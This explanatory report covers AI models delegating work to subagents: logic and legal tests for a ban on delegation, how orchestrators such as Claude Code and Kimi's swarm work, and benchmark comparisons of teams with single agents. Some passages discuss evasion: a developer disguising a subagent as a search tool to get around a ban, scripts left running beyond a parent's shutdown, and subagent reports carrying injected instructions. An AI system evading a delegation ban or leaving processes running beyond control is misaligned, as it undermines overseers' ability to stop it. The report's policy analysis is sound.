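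*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people own and AIs run. Each of its actions must carry a digital certificate, and whatever the AIs inside do with the certificate counts as the company's act. This gives plaintiffs somebody to sue. But the A-corp doesn't help with a ban on delegation, because one that used a thousand subagents from five developers would legally have done all the work itself.

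Moving a system is different from copying it. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) bases an agent's identity on its lasting memory, code and records of who it is, and treats the model and the computer as replaceable. On this account, a system that changes servers on Wednesday and finishes the contracts on Friday has done its own work, even if its developer updated the model in between. Running two copies at once is replication, which the paper treats separately.

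If a rule is meant to limit reach, it makes most sense to treat a copy running alongside the original as a helper, because a thousand copies can do as much as a thousand unrelated agents and will probably cooperate better.

### Can one agent guarantee another's choice?

Philosophers have worked since the 1980s on a logic of "seeing to it that", or stit for short, which offers a more principled way to separate a tool from a delegate. An agent sees to a result if its choice guarantees that result regardless of what the other agents choose, as *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) puts it. A stricter version, which Franz von Kutschera and John Horty developed independently, adds that the result must not have been settled already. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) defines it in effect as follows:

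i deliberately sees to it that P = i's choice guarantees P, and P could have failed to happen

The logic also assumes that agents choose independently. Any option open to one agent is compatible with any option open to another, so no agent's choice can take away another's options.

Belnap and Perloff's *In the realm of agents* applies the logic to cases in which one agent sees to it that another sees to something. Such cases are impossible under independence and the stricter definition. Suppose an AI system could see to it that a freelancer sees to the translation of contract 37. The freelancer can accept or refuse the job, whatever the AI does. The AI's choice would therefore have to ensure that either choice by the freelancer guarantees the translation, even refusing. But then the contract would be translated whatever the freelancer chose, so the freelancer wouldn't have seen to it. The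 AI can see to it that the freelancer gets a paid offer, and it can make acceptance very likely, but it can't guarantee what the freelancer freely chooses.

A fixed program gives only one output for each input, so an AI that runs a calculator on 17 × 23 has itself guaranteed the answer 391. A subagent that picks its words partly at random could produce several different translations, so its parent hasn't guaranteed any particular one. This fits the common intuition that you do the arithmetic yourself when you use a calculator, but get someone else to translate when you use a subagent.

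The intuition is less secure than the proof, however. Developers can often remove the randomness from a language model, so that the same instructions always produce the same translation. The subagent would then count as a fixed program in the logic, although it still weighs up the indemnity clause in the same way. The logic depends on what a choice settles, and the parent can settle a translation without knowing what it will contain.

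Independence is also doubtful for subagents. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) notes that Brian Chellas's original version of the logic didn't include it. An orchestrator writes its subagent's instructions, picks its tools and can interrupt it, so it can remove options from the subagent. The more tightly the orchestrator controls the subagent, the more the subagent's work counts as the orchestrator's own under the logic, as with Armstrong's fully controlled robot. Requiring a strict guarantee would be too demanding in any case, since a power cut could stop the AI from finishing even the contracts it translates alone.

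### What the law means by a subagent

Lawyers have dealt with helpers of helpers for much longer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, with power to affect the principal's legal relations. A broker who can sign a lease for a client fits this definition well, but a freelancer who only translates a company's contracts usually doesn't, because the translation doesn't bind the company to anything. Legal agency is mostly about authority, so it leaves out much ordinary delegation.

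In law, a subagent is someone an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs the principal's permission to appoint one and has to answer to the principal for what the subagent does. Traditionally, agents could pass on mechanical tasks without asking, but not tasks that called for their own judgement or skill. An estate agent could have a clerk post the letters but not negotiate the price. This common-law distinction is similar to the discretion test.

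A non-delegable duty in law is much weaker than a doing-it-yourself objective. Someone with such a duty may hire another person to do the work, but remains liable if it goes wrong. Under a doing-it-yourself objective, an agent gets no credit for a freelancer's translation, even if it is flawless. A portrait commissioned from a particular painter is a closer parallel, because the customer can reject a substitute's picture even if it is better.

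Desai and Riedl regard AI agents as software, not people, and advise against applying agency law to them directly. They would use the law as a list of harms to prevent and leave much of the prevention to engineering. This seems right for a ban on delegation, because software has to allow or block a subagent before it starts, while a court can decide months later whether a clerk exceeded the agent's authority.

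### Eight cases

In the table below, "yes" means a test points towards delegation. The read-only subagent runs on its parent's model, works toward the same goal and stops when its parent does. The forked copy starts with its parent's memories and permissions and runs on a separate server. The script has a password but contains no model.

| Helper | Would adapt | Has discretion | Other weights or goal | Receives authority | Outlasts its parent |
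|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Compiler | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Search tool that uses a model | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read-only subagent | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Forked copy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another company's agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Script left running | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freelancer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Yes |

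The read-only subagent and the script left running get opposite answers in every column. The subagent does reasoning for its parent but can't change anything, while the script keeps making changes and does no reasoning. No single test can satisfy everyone, because someone who wants to know whether an AI did its own intellectual work will worry about the subagent, and someone who wants to be able to switch everything off will worry about the script.

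A ban therefore has to combine tests, and it could do so more or less strictly.

| Definition | What counts as delegation | Which of the eight it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Using any helper that adapts, has discretion, receives authority or outlasts its parent | All except the calculator and the compiler |
| Middle | Giving part of the task to a helper that adapts and has discretion | The read-only subagent, the forked copy, the other company's agent and the freelancer, and perhaps the search tool |
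| Loose | As in the middle definition, but only if the helper also has other weights or goals and outlasts its parent | The other company's agent and the freelancer |

The strict definition would rule out useful actions, such as using a search engine that summarises pages with a model or leaving a backup running overnight. It would also be hard to enforce completely. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a system can create subagents by accident, because a search through a rich enough set of possible programs may find one that does its own searching. For example, an AI that tries out thousands of small programs to sort claim files might end up with a helper it didn't intend to make.

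The loose definition restricts developers little, but most of the safety argument no longer applies under it. A system could run any number of copies of itself as long as they kept the same weights and goal, and a developer with enough computers could do almost everything that way.

The middle definition is the most sensible of the three. It matches Korinek and Balwit's account of delegation and covers the subagents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's products start. It doesn't cover the script, so anyone who adopts it for safety should add a separate rule against leaving programs running.

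The search tool is still hard to classify because it may contain a model. It can reasonably be called a tool if the model reads the results once and writes a summary. But a model that runs in a loop, deciding after each search whether to run another, is an agent by the usual definition and does the same job as a read-only subagent. A developer could therefore get around the ban by offering a subagent as a search tool. If another company runs the tool, asking that company may be the only way to find out whether it contains an agent.

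## How do orchestrator systems work, and where could their advantage come from?

There would be no reason to disguise a subagent as a search tool unless subagents were useful. Following one request through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helps show what they add.

Suppose customers of the translation company sometimes see somebody else's contract on its website, and a programmer asks Claude Code to find out why and fix it. The agent that receives the request acts as the orchestrator. It has a list of subagents with a short description of each, and Anthropic says Claude uses these descriptions to decide when to delegate. One subagent, Explore, can search code but not change it. The orchestrator picks Explore, chooses how thorough the search should be and writes a message describing the task.

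Explore starts with a fresh context window. It gets its own standing instructions and the orchestrator's message, but not the conversation so far or the files the orchestrator has already read. If the programmer mentioned earlier that the trouble began on Tuesday, Explore gets this detail only if the orchestrator put it in the message. Like nearly all subagents, Explore also has no tool for asking the user questions.

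Explore may read 200 files while the orchestrator does other work, but it sends back only a final report, perhaps half a page long. Claude Code scans the report first, because the subagent may have read a file or web page containing text that imitates instructions. It also labels the report as coming from a subagent, without the user's authority. The orchestrator then writes the fix itself, or starts another subagent that is allowed to edit files, and tells the programmer what it found.

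OpenAI's Codex works much the same way. In mid-2026, OpenAI also documented an experimental feature for repetitive jobs, in which Codex reads a spreadsheet, starts one subagent per row and collects the results in a new spreadsheet. The company with 100 contracts could list them this way. Each subagent has to report exactly once, and if one stops without reporting, Codex marks its row as an error.

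### Subagents that report and teammates that talk

Subagents like these mostly report to the orchestrator, not to each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a looser arrangement, which is experimental and off by default. A lead agent starts several teammates, each a full Claude Code session with its own context window, and they share a task list. A teammate that finishes one task can claim the next free one that doesn't depend on unfinished work.

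Teammates can also message one another directly. If one decides that a recurring term should be translated as "indemnify", it can tell the other translators immediately. An ordinary subagent would usually put this in its report, and the others might finish before the orchestrator passed it on.

Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates because each one uses its own tokens. Like OpenAI, it advises against using a team for steps that have to happen in order. It also warns that teammates editing the same file can overwrite each other's work. Anthropic says the lead sometimes starts doing the tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, saw the same behavior when it tried to train a model to delegate.

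### From written instructions to training

People wrote the early orchestration rules by hand. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* describes an employee who tried in 2025 to automate daily stock market research with a program full of if-else rules. About 100 lines in, she stopped and said, "I'm hand-coding a multi-agent system." The company wondered whether a model could learn to decide when to split up work and what to delegate.

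Its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how it trained one to do so with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the choices that earn a higher reward. Only the orchestrator learns. Its subagents are fixed versions of a model saved earlier in training. If both learned at once, it would be hard to know which deserved credit for a right answer, because a team can reach one even when a subagent makes a mistake.

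The orchestrator's reward is:

Reward = a × (bonus for starting subagents) + b × (share of subtasks finished) + quality of the result

Suppose a and b both start at 0.2 and each of the three quantities can be at most 1. A correct answer that the orchestrator finds alone gets a reward of 1, while the same answer from a team that finishes all its subtasks gets up to 1.4. Moonshot adds this bonus because the orchestrator otherwise tends to end up doing everything alone, which the report calls serial collapse. But an orchestrator could also get the bonus by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the reward includes a term for finished subtasks. Both a and b shrink to zero during training, until only the quality of the result counts.

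Quality alone gives no reason to prefer a team, so Moonshot also limits the time available, which it measures in "critical steps". The critical steps for each stage are the orchestrator's steps plus those of its slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start ten subagents, the slowest takes 40 steps and the other nine take 25 each, the stage takes 41 critical steps, although the agents take 266 steps in total. An eleventh subagent helps only if it takes work away from the slowest. Moonshot also chose training tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many unrelated sources, but didn't tell the model to split them up.

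This is almost the reverse of training a doing-it-yourself objective. A developer could use the same method to discourage delegation by penalizing it heavily enough that it never increased the total reward. Serial collapse suggests that this might not be very hard. Comparisons between Moonshot's swarm and the same model working alone also need care, because the model practised delegating on tasks that suited delegation. If Moonshot had put that effort into teaching it to work alone, the gap might be smaller.

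Other companies say less about how they train orchestrators. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found only one public industrial case in its collection, Kimi K2.5, that explicitly disclosed training its orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Moonshot's newer K3 Swarm can direct up to 300 subagents and, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, still relies on the same kind of training.

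### Working at the same time

A team could do better than a single agent because its members work in parallel, start with fresh context, specialise or check each other's work. A ban on delegation reduces performance less if a single agent can get the same benefits some other way.

The gain from working in parallel is the easiest to calculate. Suppose one agent needs ten hours for the 100 contracts: nine to translate them, and one to build a glossary and check the finished set for consistency. Ten subagents can share the nine hours but not the other one, so the job takes 1.9 hours and is 5.3 times as fast. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the general formula. If n workers can share a fraction p of the work equally:

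Greatest speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

With p at 0.9 and ten workers, this is 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. If the job is instead one long contract in which most clauses depend on earlier ones, the workers might be able to share only 30% of it. The greatest speed-up would then be 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4, and even a million workers would barely improve it.

These figures leave out the time spent on coordination. If the orchestrator spends six minutes briefing each subagent and reading its report, ten subagents add an hour of coordination. The ten-hour job then takes 2.9 hours, and the speed-up falls to 3.4.

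| Workers | They can share 90% | They can share 90%, with six minutes' coordination each | They can share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The job would take longer with 100 subagents than with one agent working alone. Real orchestrators can reduce the time spent on coordination by briefing several subagents at once or having subagents manage others, but they can't eliminate it.

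On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, *Kimi K2.5* reports that the swarm reached a given standard 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with a larger speed-up at higher standards. If the amount of work was otherwise the same, a speed-up of 4.5 means that the work the subagents couldn't divide among themselves, including coordination, took at most 22% of the single agent's total time.

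A single agent can get some of this speed without delegating. It can write a script that downloads 100 files at once, and it can run on faster hardware. A model that ran 5.3 times as fast would match the ten subagents even if coordination took them no time, and it would speed up the glossary as well. But a language model writes one token after another, and there is a limit to how much speed money can buy at any given time, so adding nine more subagents is much easier. Speed is probably the hardest of the four advantages for a single agent to replace.

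### Starting with fresh context

Some material is too long for any one context window. OpenAI gives the example of a document of several million tokens, which Codex can divide among subagents that return only the main points. Moonshot argues that an agent surveying 100 companies alone will fill its window and have to shorten its notes, and that the lost information makes its later reasoning worse.

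That is true, but a subagent's report loses information too. In the website example, half a page replaced 200 files. The subagent does have the advantage of writing its summary at the end of a limited job, when it knows what mattered, while an agent working alone may have to shorten its notes halfway through.

A larger window postpones the problem. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* lists a window of one million tokens for the K3 model, enough for about 62 of the contracts and their translations. Claude Code automatically compresses its own conversations and those of its subagents as their windows fill up. A single agent translating the contracts hardly needs a larger window or compression, because it can finish one contract, save the file, clear everything except the glossary and start the next.

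A single agent can get much of the benefit of subagents by clearing old material from its context. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% alone, 74.9% alone when it discarded old material, and 78.4% as a swarm. Discarding old material therefore closed 14.3 points of the 17.8-point gap.

Fresh context can also be a drawback, because a subagent that starts without the conversation may need time to gather background. Anthropic advises keeping work in the main conversation when planning, writing and testing all draw on the same background. It also suggests using a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. When the work needs that background, a fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent because it can reuse text the model has already processed, but it loses the advantage of a nearly empty context window.

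### Specialising

An orchestrator can suit each subagent to its task. According to *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models act as orchestrators, the orchestrator chooses a role, model, tools and instructions for each subagent it creates.

A single agent can copy most of this by changing roles. Anthropic offers reusable instructions called skills, which an agent can load into the main conversation when it needs them. The translating agent could load guidance on leases for one contract and on shipping for the next. It can also give up its editing tools while it plans and take them back afterwards. The subagents in Moonshot's tests all ran on K2.5, although their titles suggest different experts, so one agent could in principle have taken each role in turn.

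An agent working alone can't easily acquire the abilities of another model. If a competitor's model is better at Portuguese, no set of instructions will fully make up the difference. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes a research preview called Claw Groups, in which agents running any model can work together with people. Using different models can also save money. Claude Code, for example, can send simple searches to a cheaper model. A developer who bans delegation could let the agent switch models between tasks, but this reopens the question of whether it is still the same agent.

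### Checking independently

In Anthropic's experience, an agent looking for the cause of a fault tends to stop once it finds one plausible explanation. Anthropic suggests giving five agents different explanations and having them try to disprove each other's. It expects the surviving explanation to be much more likely to be right, though it gives no figures. Moonshot likewise recommends its swarm when agents should reach their own conclusions before the orchestrator reconciles them.

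The benefit depends on how independent the checkers are. Suppose each misses 20% of the mistakes in a translation. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the mistakes will get past both checkers. If they always miss the same mistakes, 20% will still get through. Copies of one model have learned the same things in the same way, so two copies probably both miss well over 4%.

This makes it easier for a single agent to do without them. It can save its translation, clear its context and compare the translation with the original without seeing the reasoning that produced it. A second copy of the model with the same two documents would be in almost the same position. The agent can also use tools that don't share its blind spots, such as a program that compares every number in the two versions. But a ban on delegation rules out a second opinion from a different model or a person, which is likely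 to be more useful.

### Four ways to measure the cost of a ban

The cost of a ban depends on what researchers hold equal when they compare a system that may delegate with one that works alone.

- **Equal computation:** both systems may use the same amount of computation, often measured in tokens. Researchers call this a compute-matched comparison.
- **Equal elapsed time:** both have to stop at the same moment, however much computation they use before then.
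- **Equal price:** both may spend the same amount of money.
- **No limit:** both may use as much computation, time and money as they like.

Suppose that translating a contract takes 16,000 tokens alone but 20,000 in a team of ten, because of the briefings, the reports and the repeated reading of the glossary. The single agent uses a model that costs $10 per million tokens. The team mostly uses a cheaper one that is good enough for the job, and pays $5 on average. The timings are the same as before, with six minutes of coordination for each subagent. Leaving aside the tokens for the glossary and the final check, the results are:

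| Yardstick | Limit | Contracts finished alone | Contracts finished by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal computation | 1.6 million tokens | 100 | 80 |
| Equal elapsed time | 2.9 hours | 21 | 100 |
| Equal price | $8 | 50 | 80 |
| No limit | None | 100 | 100 |

Which of the two systems wins depends on what is held equal. With equal computation, the single agent wins because it spends nothing on coordination, so a ban on delegation would do no harm. With equal elapsed time, the team wins because the comparison ignores its extra tokens, and a ban would mean 79 fewer contracts. The team also wins at equal price, but only because its tokens are cheaper. If both used the same model at the same price, the single agent would win on that measure too.

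With no limit, both finish everything, and only the quality of the translations could separate them. This comparison shows whether delegation can achieve anything a single agent never could, but few customers can wait forever or pay any price. For the company with a Friday deadline, elapsed time matters most if the work is urgent, and price if it isn't. A researcher who wants to know whether dividing up the work helps in itself, and not just by using more computation, should give both the same amount of computation.

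Published results are easy to misread when the metric is unclear. Moonshot's critical steps, for example, measure something close to elapsed time. In the stage with ten subagents, the count excludes the 225 steps taken by the nine faster ones, but those steps still cost money.

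## With equal computing budgets, does a team of agents beat a single agent?

With the same amount of computation, a team of agents usually does no better than a single agent, and it often does much worse on step-by-step tasks. It can do far better on work that splits into separate parts. Some results from tests published in 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict each other, but much of the disagreement comes from which tasks the researchers chose and how well they equipped the single agent.

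### Five ways to organise the same agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. It covered 260 configurations, each consisting of one model, organised in one way, working on one set of tasks. They aimed to keep the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same and vary only the model and the organisation. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gives more detailed results. It first appeared in December 2025 with 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and the team later extended it to the same 260 configurations on six.

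| Architecture | How the agents work | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in one loop | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work without contact, and a last step joins their answers together unchecked | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree | 26.1 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator directs three subagents, which report only to it | 27.7 |
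| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also message each other | 44.3 |

The centralized design is closest to the subagents in Claude Code and Codex. The next table gives the share of tasks each kind of system completed, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | About 55% (independent) |
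| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | About 21% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | About 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
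| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Kim and colleagues mostly report relative changes, which can sound larger than changes in percentage points. The centralized team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, and the decentralized team did 9.2% better on web navigation, a gain of 2.9 percentage points. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams did 0.3% worse on average across all six benchmarks, but that average is a poor guide to any one benchmark.

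The agents' step-by-step records help explain the difference. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Only the crafting was worth assigning, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. On a question about a merger, however, a single agent had to go through news and company filings one after another and covered neither very well. A team could give regulation and news to one agent, filings to a second and the effects on operations to a third.

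The preprint's most striking figure is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. This can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, since single agents already failed 53.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They also give a more ordinary measure:

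Error ratio = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, so their ratio is 63.0 / 53.4, or about 1.2. The order of the larger figures still makes sense, because an orchestrator that compares its subagents' answers can catch a mistake that an independent team would copy into the result.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent already did. Once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents is unlikely to improve the result. The threshold comes from a formula they fitted to all 260 configurations. Leaving out the terms that don't matter here, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to:

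0.040 − 0.236 × z

where z is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit falls to zero when z is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

That threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and either end would move the threshold a long way. The evidence for the −0.236 is also weaker under a stricter check that accounts for similarity between results on the same benchmark. Its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The single agent's score still predicts a system's performance under this check, but that mostly reflects the fact that some tasks are easier for every system.

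The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores reproduce that result if we compare each single agent with the best of the four teams. But each score on these benchmarks comes from only 20 tasks, so one task is worth five percentage points. The one wrong prediction was for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 65% alone and 70% in its best team, a difference of one task. When a single agent scores as low as 15%, the reason may be partly bad luck, and the four teams have four chances to beat it. The threshold would therefore make some correct predictions even if teams made no real difference.

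In the journal article, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The first preprint made stronger claims. Its formula explained 51% of the variation in held-out results, while the journal version's formula explains 37%. A much simpler formula, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. The estimated penalty for using teams on tasks with many tools also shrank, from −0.330 in the preprint to −0.096 in the journal article, where it fails the stricter check. The 45% threshold stayed the same.

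If the threshold is roughly right, teams should become less useful as models improve. Kim and colleagues cite earlier evidence for this from Mingyan Gao and colleagues, who found in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems? Why Not Both?* (2025) that the benefits of teams shrink with better models and that leading models often beat teams. But the preprint also has results for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

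| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

All three models have the same score on an index of general ability, yet the two Gemini models gained 14 points from a team and GPT-5.2 gained only three. The benefit seems to depend on how hard the model finds the task, not on how advanced the model is. A better model will score above 45% on today's benchmarks, but people will then give it harder work, on which it may well score below 45% again. The fitted formula wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, although it had predicted the right architecture in 87% of earlier held-out configurations.

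### Were the budgets really equal?

The preprint describes the computing budgets inconsistently. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched the total number of steps, and in another that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per task. But their listed settings allow a single agent at most ten steps, while the three subagents in a centralized team could each take three steps in up to five rounds, or 45 in total. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded about equally often overall, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

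Any inequality of this kind favours the teams, which makes their losses on planning more convincing and their gains on financial analysis less so. Even the independent teams, whose members never communicate, did 57% better than a single agent on finance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from doing more research, which a single agent with more steps could also have done.

*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It introduces BenchAgent, a testing framework that gives every system the same tools and counts costs the same way. The paper compares six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use, all running on GPT-4.1. Five of the six teams scored between 2.56 and 11.29 points below the single agent and cost more relative to their accuracy. The sixth, EvoAgent, scored too close to the single agent to tell which was better.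 BenchAgent measures spending but doesn't equalise it. However, a team that spends more and still scores lower would be unlikely to do better on a smaller budget.

### Why messages cannot add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. It relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which holds that processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that the members of a team pass on. Since the team produces M from C:

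I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, meaning how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y.

Suppose a customer wants to know which of four equally likely offices signed a contract. The full contract identifies the office, so it carries two bits of information about the answer, enough to pick one option out of four. A subagent reads the contract and reports only that the office is in Portugal, where two of the four are. Its report carries one bit, so someone who reads only the report can expect to be right at most half the time.

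In the proof, a single agent has all of C. It could write the same messages as the team and answer from them in the same way, and would then be right exactly as often. Its best strategy is therefore at least that good, and may be better because the agent can also use details that the messages leave out.

This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, which real models do not. Tran and Kiela represent imperfect use as working from a damaged copy of C. More damage can only lower the agent's best possible accuracy. The theorem no longer guarantees that the single agent will match the team, because well-chosen messages may preserve more of the relevant information than the damaged copy does.

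The theorem also does not account for the work needed to use information. A 600-digit product of two primes determines both primes, but a message stating them is far more useful to an agent with a limited computing budget. The inequality therefore supports single agents most strongly where an agent can easily use everything it has read.

### A test with equal limits on reasoning

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require a chain of facts, such as where the director of a film based on a particular novel was born. They tried four models, two from Google and two with public weights, and capped the tokens each system could use to reason before answering. The agents in a team had to share the same allowance that a single agent got.

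They tried five kinds of team, three of which appear below. In the sequential team, a planner breaks the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In a debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In an ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one of the answers. The figures show accuracy averaged over all four models and two sets of questions.

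| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because no system can reason usefully in 100 tokens. The limit is also only approximate for Google's models. On the harder questions, reported usage for the sequential team running Gemini 2.5 Pro was 320 tokens when the limit was 100.

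The scores in the last row are close, but systems with the same token limit can use different numbers of tokens. On one set of questions with a 10,000-token limit, the single agent running Alibaba's Qwen3 and the ensemble both got 26.3% of the answers right, but the single agent used an average of 1,307 tokens, less than a quarter of the ensemble's 5,571. The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions. With a 5,000-token limit, a debate scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for a single agent. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, closing most of the gap.

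To see how the two approaches fail, Tran and Kiela compared the single agent and the sequential team on 1,175 of the harder questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both were right on 265 and wrong on 714. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the team on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other names. This sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but it also led the team away from the question.

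They then damaged the agents' reasoning to imitate a model that uses its context badly. When they replaced 30% of the reasoning tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Masking tokens gave a similar result. When they added irrelevant sentences on a related topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. That last test is probably the closest to an ordinary session full of old notes and logs, so the others may exaggerate how soon a team becomes worthwhile. None of the tests used contexts anywhere near as long as 100 contracts.

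### When a budget goes further with many agents

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out mathematically when it is better to divide a fixed budget among many agents than to spend it all on one. Their main case is a question with two possible answers, and they measure accuracy by how far it exceeds guessing:

Edge = 2 × (chance of being right) − 1

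An agent that is right 55% of the time has an edge of 0.10. Multiplying a single agent's budget by x multiplies its edge by x to the power β. A high β means the agent makes good use of extra computation.

In the team, agents vote in small groups, each group passes its majority answer up a level, and the groups' answers go into another vote. The team can't simply hold one big vote, because no agent can read an unlimited number of messages. For groups of three, their model implies that each round of voting multiplies a small edge by:

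α = γ × (ρ + 1.5 × (1 − ρ))

Here γ is the fraction of the edge that a message preserves, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' mistakes. If the agents always make the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and voting does not help. If α is below 1, each round makes the answer less reliable, and a large enough team does no better than guessing.

If α is above 1, the edge grows by a factor of N^s, where N is the number of agents and s = log α / log 3. But dividing the budget among N agents shrinks each one's edge by a factor of N^β, so the team beats the single agent exactly when s is greater than β.

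Suppose that γ is 0.9 and ρ is 0.2, so that α is 1.26 and s is 0.21. Nine agents that are each right 55% of the time can hold two rounds of voting, which raises the edge from 0.10 to about 0.16 and the accuracy to 58%. A single agent with the whole budget beats the team if β is 0.3, because its edge rises to 0.19 and it is right 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the team wins, because the single agent's edge rises only to about 0.125 and it is right 56% of the time.

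| Correlation of mistakes (ρ) | Edge kept by messages (γ) | Gain per round (α) | Team wins if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 | Never |

This helps explain why Tran and Kiela found a smaller gap at larger budgets. Between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, their single agents improved by only 0.8 points, while the ensembles improved by 8.7. The ensembles caught up with the single agents but didn't beat them, perhaps because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

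Liu and colleagues checked their formulas only in simulations that share the theory's assumptions. To use the formulas, a company would have to measure β, γ and ρ for its own tasks, and these values could change with every new model. The theory also leaves out the main attraction of a team for financial analysis, which is that agents can look up different things instead of voting on the same one.

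### Small models that beat larger ones

The best evidence for teams comes from *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* by Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026). Their orchestrator, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, had three subagents of the same size, one to search the web, one to run code and one to read files. They compared this team with two single agents that used the tools directly, one running the same model and the other a Qwen3 model four times as large. In the results below, the single agents and the orchestrator could reason at length before acting, but the subagents could not.

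| Test | Small model alone | Team of small models | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (assistant tasks that need tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
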